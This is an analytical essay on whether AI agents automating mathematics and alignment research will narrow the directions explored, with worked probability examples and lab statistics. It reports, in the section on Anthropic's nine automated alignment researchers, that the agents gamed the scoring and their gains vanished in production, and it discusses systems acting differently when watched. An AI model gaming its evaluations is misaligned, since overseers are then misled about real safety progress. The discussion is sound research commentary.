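
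Solved problems can lead to new questions, but someone has to understand the solutions first. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's manuscripts could do all sorts of new things with them. In an early example, Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's October arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated vanishing, and work on the Riemann proof began around the same time. McBurnett reports that Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it and finding the right version of it.

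Wilton worries about the supply of open problems, which he describes as a resource that the community built up over decades or even centuries and that gives it long-term goals. AI can now use up these problems much faster than people have been replacing them. Researchers also have a new reason for secrecy, since anyone who hears of a promising question can direct many AI agents at it before the original project has time to develop. If mathematicians stop sharing their questions, each will know of fewer directions, and more of them will duplicate each other's work.

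### Why cheap checking favours bold attempts

Bold attempts usually fail, and some failures look like successes. Suppose an AI system tries 100 modest problems and solves 60, then tries 100 bold ones and solves 2. Suppose also that a tenth of its failed attempts look like convincing proofs:

| | Correct proofs | Convincing but wrong proofs | Share of convincing proofs that are correct | Checks needed per correct proof |
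|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest problems | 60 | 4 | 94% | 1.1 |
| Bold problems | 2 | 9.8 | 17% | 5.9 |

If an expert needs a month to check each proof, finding one correct bold result takes about six months of checking, while finding a modest one takes about one month. A sensible expert might refuse to read the bold proofs. When a computer does the checking, the difference hardly matters, and it becomes worthwhile for the system to attempt thousands of problems even though it will fail to solve most of them.

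Checking long proofs by computer became much faster in 2026. Harald Helfgott announced a proof of a famous statement about sums of three primes in 2013, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. It was not formally verified until November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The difficulty had been translating ordinary mathematics into code that a computer can check. In September, Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this takes much less reading than checking the whole proof. For OpenAI's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is nine lines long and the manuscript is 199 pages.

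The advantage applies only to questions that someone has stated exactly. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 of these problems and uses a proof checker to decide what counts as a solution. It had exact Lean statements for 1,939, or about 3%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* also includes open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed solution. A search for better definitions has no such test. Easy checking can therefore encourage bold answers while drawing effort away from questions that are still vague, much as plentiful data draw scientists to a topic.

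Parts of computer science share the advantage because researchers can run a program and time it. Most of biology, medicine, geology and social science lacks it, so an AI system that suggests more bold ideas in those fields mostly adds to the backlog of untested hypotheses.

### Fewer people to choose the problems

If people pose the problems, the number of mathematicians matters even when AI does the solving. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. Those who reported a lower chance may still stay, and worried people may have been more likely to answer, but the share is large. Henry Bradford told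 Proofs and Prompts that his greatest worry was whether bright young people would still have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

The effect on breadth depends on what the remaining mathematicians do. Suppose 200 mathematicians each pick one of 100 possible directions at random. On average, they cover 87. If 60 of them leave, the other 140 cover about 76. If AI then lets each of the 140 pursue two directions, they cover about 94, more than the original 200 did.

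That gain requires mathematicians to choose directions independently. If each of the 140 picks one direction alone and takes the other from an AI model that always suggests the same ten, together they cover about 78 directions, despite doing 40% more projects than the original 200. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that models' approaches were much less diverse than people's, and that different models tended to solve the same problems. His remarks, recorded when AI had resolved only a few open problems, give some reason to expect such overlap.

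## Relying on automated research, including alignment research

A mathematician who gives an open problem to an AI system can have a computer check the answer. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, often have no such check. They can measure how often a chatbot helps with dangerous requests, but they can't yet test whether a system far more capable than any person would stay honest when nobody could follow its work. If AI agents do most of the research and favour questions that are easy to test, a company could collect thousands of sound results and still know little about these more capable systems, which worry people most.

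### How much research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that it did most of each task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

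Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the article, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Because a Claude model rated Claude's own contribution, an outsider should check the figure. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

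In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied even more by type of task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can't yet automate AI research as a whole.

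People still choose the research directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, according to a risk assessment cited in *rTaste*.

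The laboratories' figures are therefore weak evidence on whether AI picks narrower directions than people do. But agents can influence which projects people choose. Suppose one project has three steps that resemble monitoring, another has three that resemble serving code, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Agents would finish the first unaided 49% of the time (0.79³) and the second less than 2% of the time (0.25³). A researcher with a deadline would have good reason to pick the first even if the second mattered more.

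### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

Researchers use "taste" to mean judgement about which problems and experiments are worth the effort. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the part of taste needed once the problem has been chosen. It has eight open-ended tasks in AI development, including curating training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then designs the next one. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

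They score a model by

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score.

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, so the speed at which models reach good solutions has lately improved much faster than the solutions themselves.

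Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the AI systems' chosen solutions by how far they departed from the literature. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions, of which 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The result therefore doesn't show that the AI systems searched more narrowly than the experts. Tasks that are scored quickly and allow 40 hours of computing may favor recombination, whether people or AI systems do them.

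Alignment researchers often lack the quick score. Jaffe and Sherburn removed it from four of the tasks and gave the models only a loose description of the goal. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so the models might compare better with people who also lacked it. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

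Models also judged their results less carefully than the best experts did. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. A clean score can partly make up for this, since later experiments expose false leads. Skipping repeats is more dangerous when a researcher has to decide from a few noisy results whether a safety method works.

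### Nine automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has run an experiment on alignment research itself. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model has to supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for future AI systems that people may have to oversee. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* measures success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

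PGR = (trained strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's full potential − weak model's score).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80% with ideal training, and weak supervision gets it to 75%, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75.

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a server that scored their methods.

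Copies of one model can evidently converge on the same ideas, so Anthropic gave each of the nine copies a different starting direction. The directions were deliberately vague, because detailed instructions made the agents less flexible and their results worse. We can't tell from the 0.97 how much the variety contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare nine different starts with nine identical ones on the same budget, and repeat the comparison several times. Nine parallel attempts also have more chances to produce one high score than two people do.

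Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated and that the improvement disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A proof that passes a computer check is the result the mathematician wanted, but a PGR of 0.97 is only evidence about particular models and data, and people want it for what it implies about other, stronger models.

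Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical where outcomes can be graded, and that the bottleneck is shifting to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting quirks of the test. The evidence supports the first claim well, but only for one problem. If the second is right, the people who write the evaluations will largely determine which directions agents explore.

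### Problems without a score

Alignment researchers can generate as many conversations with today's models as they can pay for, but they have no data from systems that don't exist yet. An agent that learned from the existing literature may therefore help most with questions about current models. In Sun and colleagues' terms, it would be a data-reinforcing tool, though nobody has measured its r(z) for alignment.

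Human alignment researchers may already favor easier problems. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in a December 2024 postmortem of the field that most of its researchers choose problems because they are tractable rather than because solving them would remove a main obstacle to safe AI. Wentworth compared them to the drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Easy problems yield visible progress, which attracts funding and newcomers. If Wentworth is right, AI agents trained on the field's papers could repeat this pattern much faster. But the argument depends on which problems are the main obstacles, and alignment researchers disagree about that.

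The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) for starting with work that is easy to check. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as computer-checked proofs. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes as work that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily evaluate. An example is deciding what evidence would be enough to trust a system that can tell when people are testing it.

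Carlsmith proposes automating a huge amount of checkable research first, then using the lessons to automate conceptual research safely. For instance, researchers might use questions with known answers to learn how to train models to criticise arguments honestly, then have those models criticise arguments about alignment. Carlsmith thinks this has "a real shot" but could plausibly fail. In the discussion below the essay, Carlsmith accepts that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research, and calls restraint in building more capable systems extremely important.

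One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the essay disputes how far the two kinds of research can be separated. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. A researcher who trusted only measurements might conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. The commenter attributed the difference to an unstated false assumption behind one of the measurements, which more data of the same kind wouldn't have exposed.

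One such assumption in the weak-to-strong experiment is that a small model's mistakes are a fair substitute for the mistakes people would make when supervising a much stronger system. Agents can keep raising the PGR without testing that assumption. Carlsmith's order of work still makes sense, since better tools for checkable research are useful in any case, but someone has to question the assumptions while the agents run.

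Another participant asked how anyone could verify that an AI trained to produce sound conceptual insights wasn't missing many others. This objection is central to the question of breadth, because a judge can grade only the arguments an agent submits, not those it never considered.

### Who can reject a weak idea

Laboratories may rely on agents long before anyone settles these questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan in which a company uses its agents to build the safety case (the argument that a system is safe to use) for each new generation of agents. The company automates more of the research each time, and gives agents the main responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

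Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that people find hard to supervise, so reviewers can miss honest mistakes. They don't show how often this would happen. But the last step of the plan is clearly circular for fuzzy tasks, because a company has to judge the agents' conceptual work to decide that the agents are better at it.

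Better judges would help, and Anthropic has tried to measure how good AI judges are. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers prefer. People often disagree about such proposals, so Anthropic looked for pairs on which they agree.

This is a sensible test of whether a model can recognise an obviously weak proposal, but a poor guide to how well it judges neglected directions, which are more likely to divide experts. A model could get all 92 pairs right by learning the field's consensus and still overlook whatever the field overlooks. Current AI judges may also be too lenient, since they rated typical AI ideas generously in Bao and colleagues' experiment.

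### Ten directions or three

The hopeful argument is that some directions go unexplored more for lack of people than for lack of promise. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, and a run by an expert cost $9,123, so a laboratory could pay for 32 runs by the model for the price of one by an expert. Directions that no one would pay a researcher to explore might then get a first try.

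Trying many directions can be worth a lot. Suppose each direction has a 10% chance of success, and that its success doesn't depend on the others. With n directions,

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each direction independently has a 10% chance of success, pursuing ten gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and pursuing three gives 27%. A laboratory that drops seven of the ten to concentrate on three would match the original 65% only if the extra effort raised each remaining direction's chance to about 30%, because 1 − 0.7³ is 66%. Tripling the chance of success with extra staff or computing would be hard, though it may be possible where the ten projects were too small to work.

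The calculation assumes that the projects' outcomes are independent, which can easily be false when copies of one model design them all. Suppose the model assumes in all ten projects that a system behaves the same way whether or not people are watching. If that assumption is false, all ten fail. In the table, each direction's overall chance stays at 10%, and only the amount of shared risk varies.

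| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each direction's chance if it is true | At least one success in ten | At least one success in three | Chance per direction that three would need to match ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared risk) | 10% | 65% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 24% | 26% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

In the last row, the seven extra directions add only about two percentage points. A hundred more would add almost nothing, because the chance can never exceed 20%. Someone who counted projects would still conclude that the laboratory had explored widely.

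Shared errors do more damage when the same model also judges the results. In the earlier example of ten independent directions, all ten fail 35% of the time. If each failed project has a 5% chance of looking like a success, there is then a 40% chance that at least one of the ten does. A second judge that makes independent mistakes and misses a fifth of these false successes would cut the 5% to 1% and the 40% to about 10%, but another copy of the model that was fooled the first time might catch none of them.

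Cheap labour also matters less where experiments are expensive. Each of Jaffe and Sherburn's runs used 40 hours of computing, which cost about $100. If a test of an alignment method needed $100,000 of computing, replacing $9,000 of human work with $200 of AI work would lower the total cost by only 8%. Neglected directions that need only small experiments, or none, would gain the most.

There is some evidence that laboratories are putting more work into safety. OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, which it attributes to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. At Anthropic, safety received about 6% of research computing in a sample week that month, and 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. These are low estimates, because Anthropic counts work that serves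 safety and capability equally as capability work. Both laboratories' figures measure the amount of work but not the number of directions it explores, so they could rise even if a laboratory only expanded its work on one popular direction.

### Practical responses

A laboratory could use several companies' models to reduce shared errors. In the example where all ten projects share an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success is 45%. If two models each designed five of the projects and their assumptions were independent, that chance would rise to 56%, about halfway to the 65% for fully independent projects. Two companies' models produced similar ideas in Chen, Zhao and Cohan's experiment, so real models are unlikely to be that independent. Different ideas can also contain the same mistake. Laboratories could test for this by giving several models old alignment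 claims that researchers later refuted, and counting how often the models accept the same false ones. If two models each accepted 20% of the claims and their errors were independent, both would accept only 4% of them.

Adding more copies of one model is a weaker remedy. *rTaste* compared a single agent with a team of agents that used the same model, and found that the team proposed no measurably better experiments on average. Assigning each copy its own direction, as in Anthropic's experiment, helps them differ and takes almost no effort. But the breadth of the directions depends on who writes them, and nine directions from one team may all avoid the same hard problem. A shared forum could also undo the assignment if every agent copies the first method that scores well. To prevent this, agents could work separately for the first few days, or each could have to spend a minimum budget on its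 own direction.

It is already normal for people to choose the questions that agents work on, but this keeps research broad only if enough people do the choosing. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. When a few managers set priorities for that much labour, their blind spots matter more than before. Laboratories or funders could give agent budgets to outside researchers with different views of the problem and let them choose the questions. Wentworth's complaint also applies here, because people who need visible results will point their agents at easy problems.

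Funders could pay researchers to build evaluations for the remaining directions, which have no data and no score, much as Zhicheng Lin proposed better datasets for fields that have made little use of AI. Anthropic's view of the bottleneck supports this. A new evaluation can also cause crowding, so it would be better to fund several rival tests of the same property than one standard test, and to hide some of them from the agents. Jaffe and Sherburn used hidden tests on a small scale, showing models the score on one set of examples and grading them on another. For conceptual questions, the most useful new data may be written records of expert disagreements, with each side's best arguments and what changed people's minds. An AI judge could learn more about unpopular ideas from these records than from cases where everyone already agrees.
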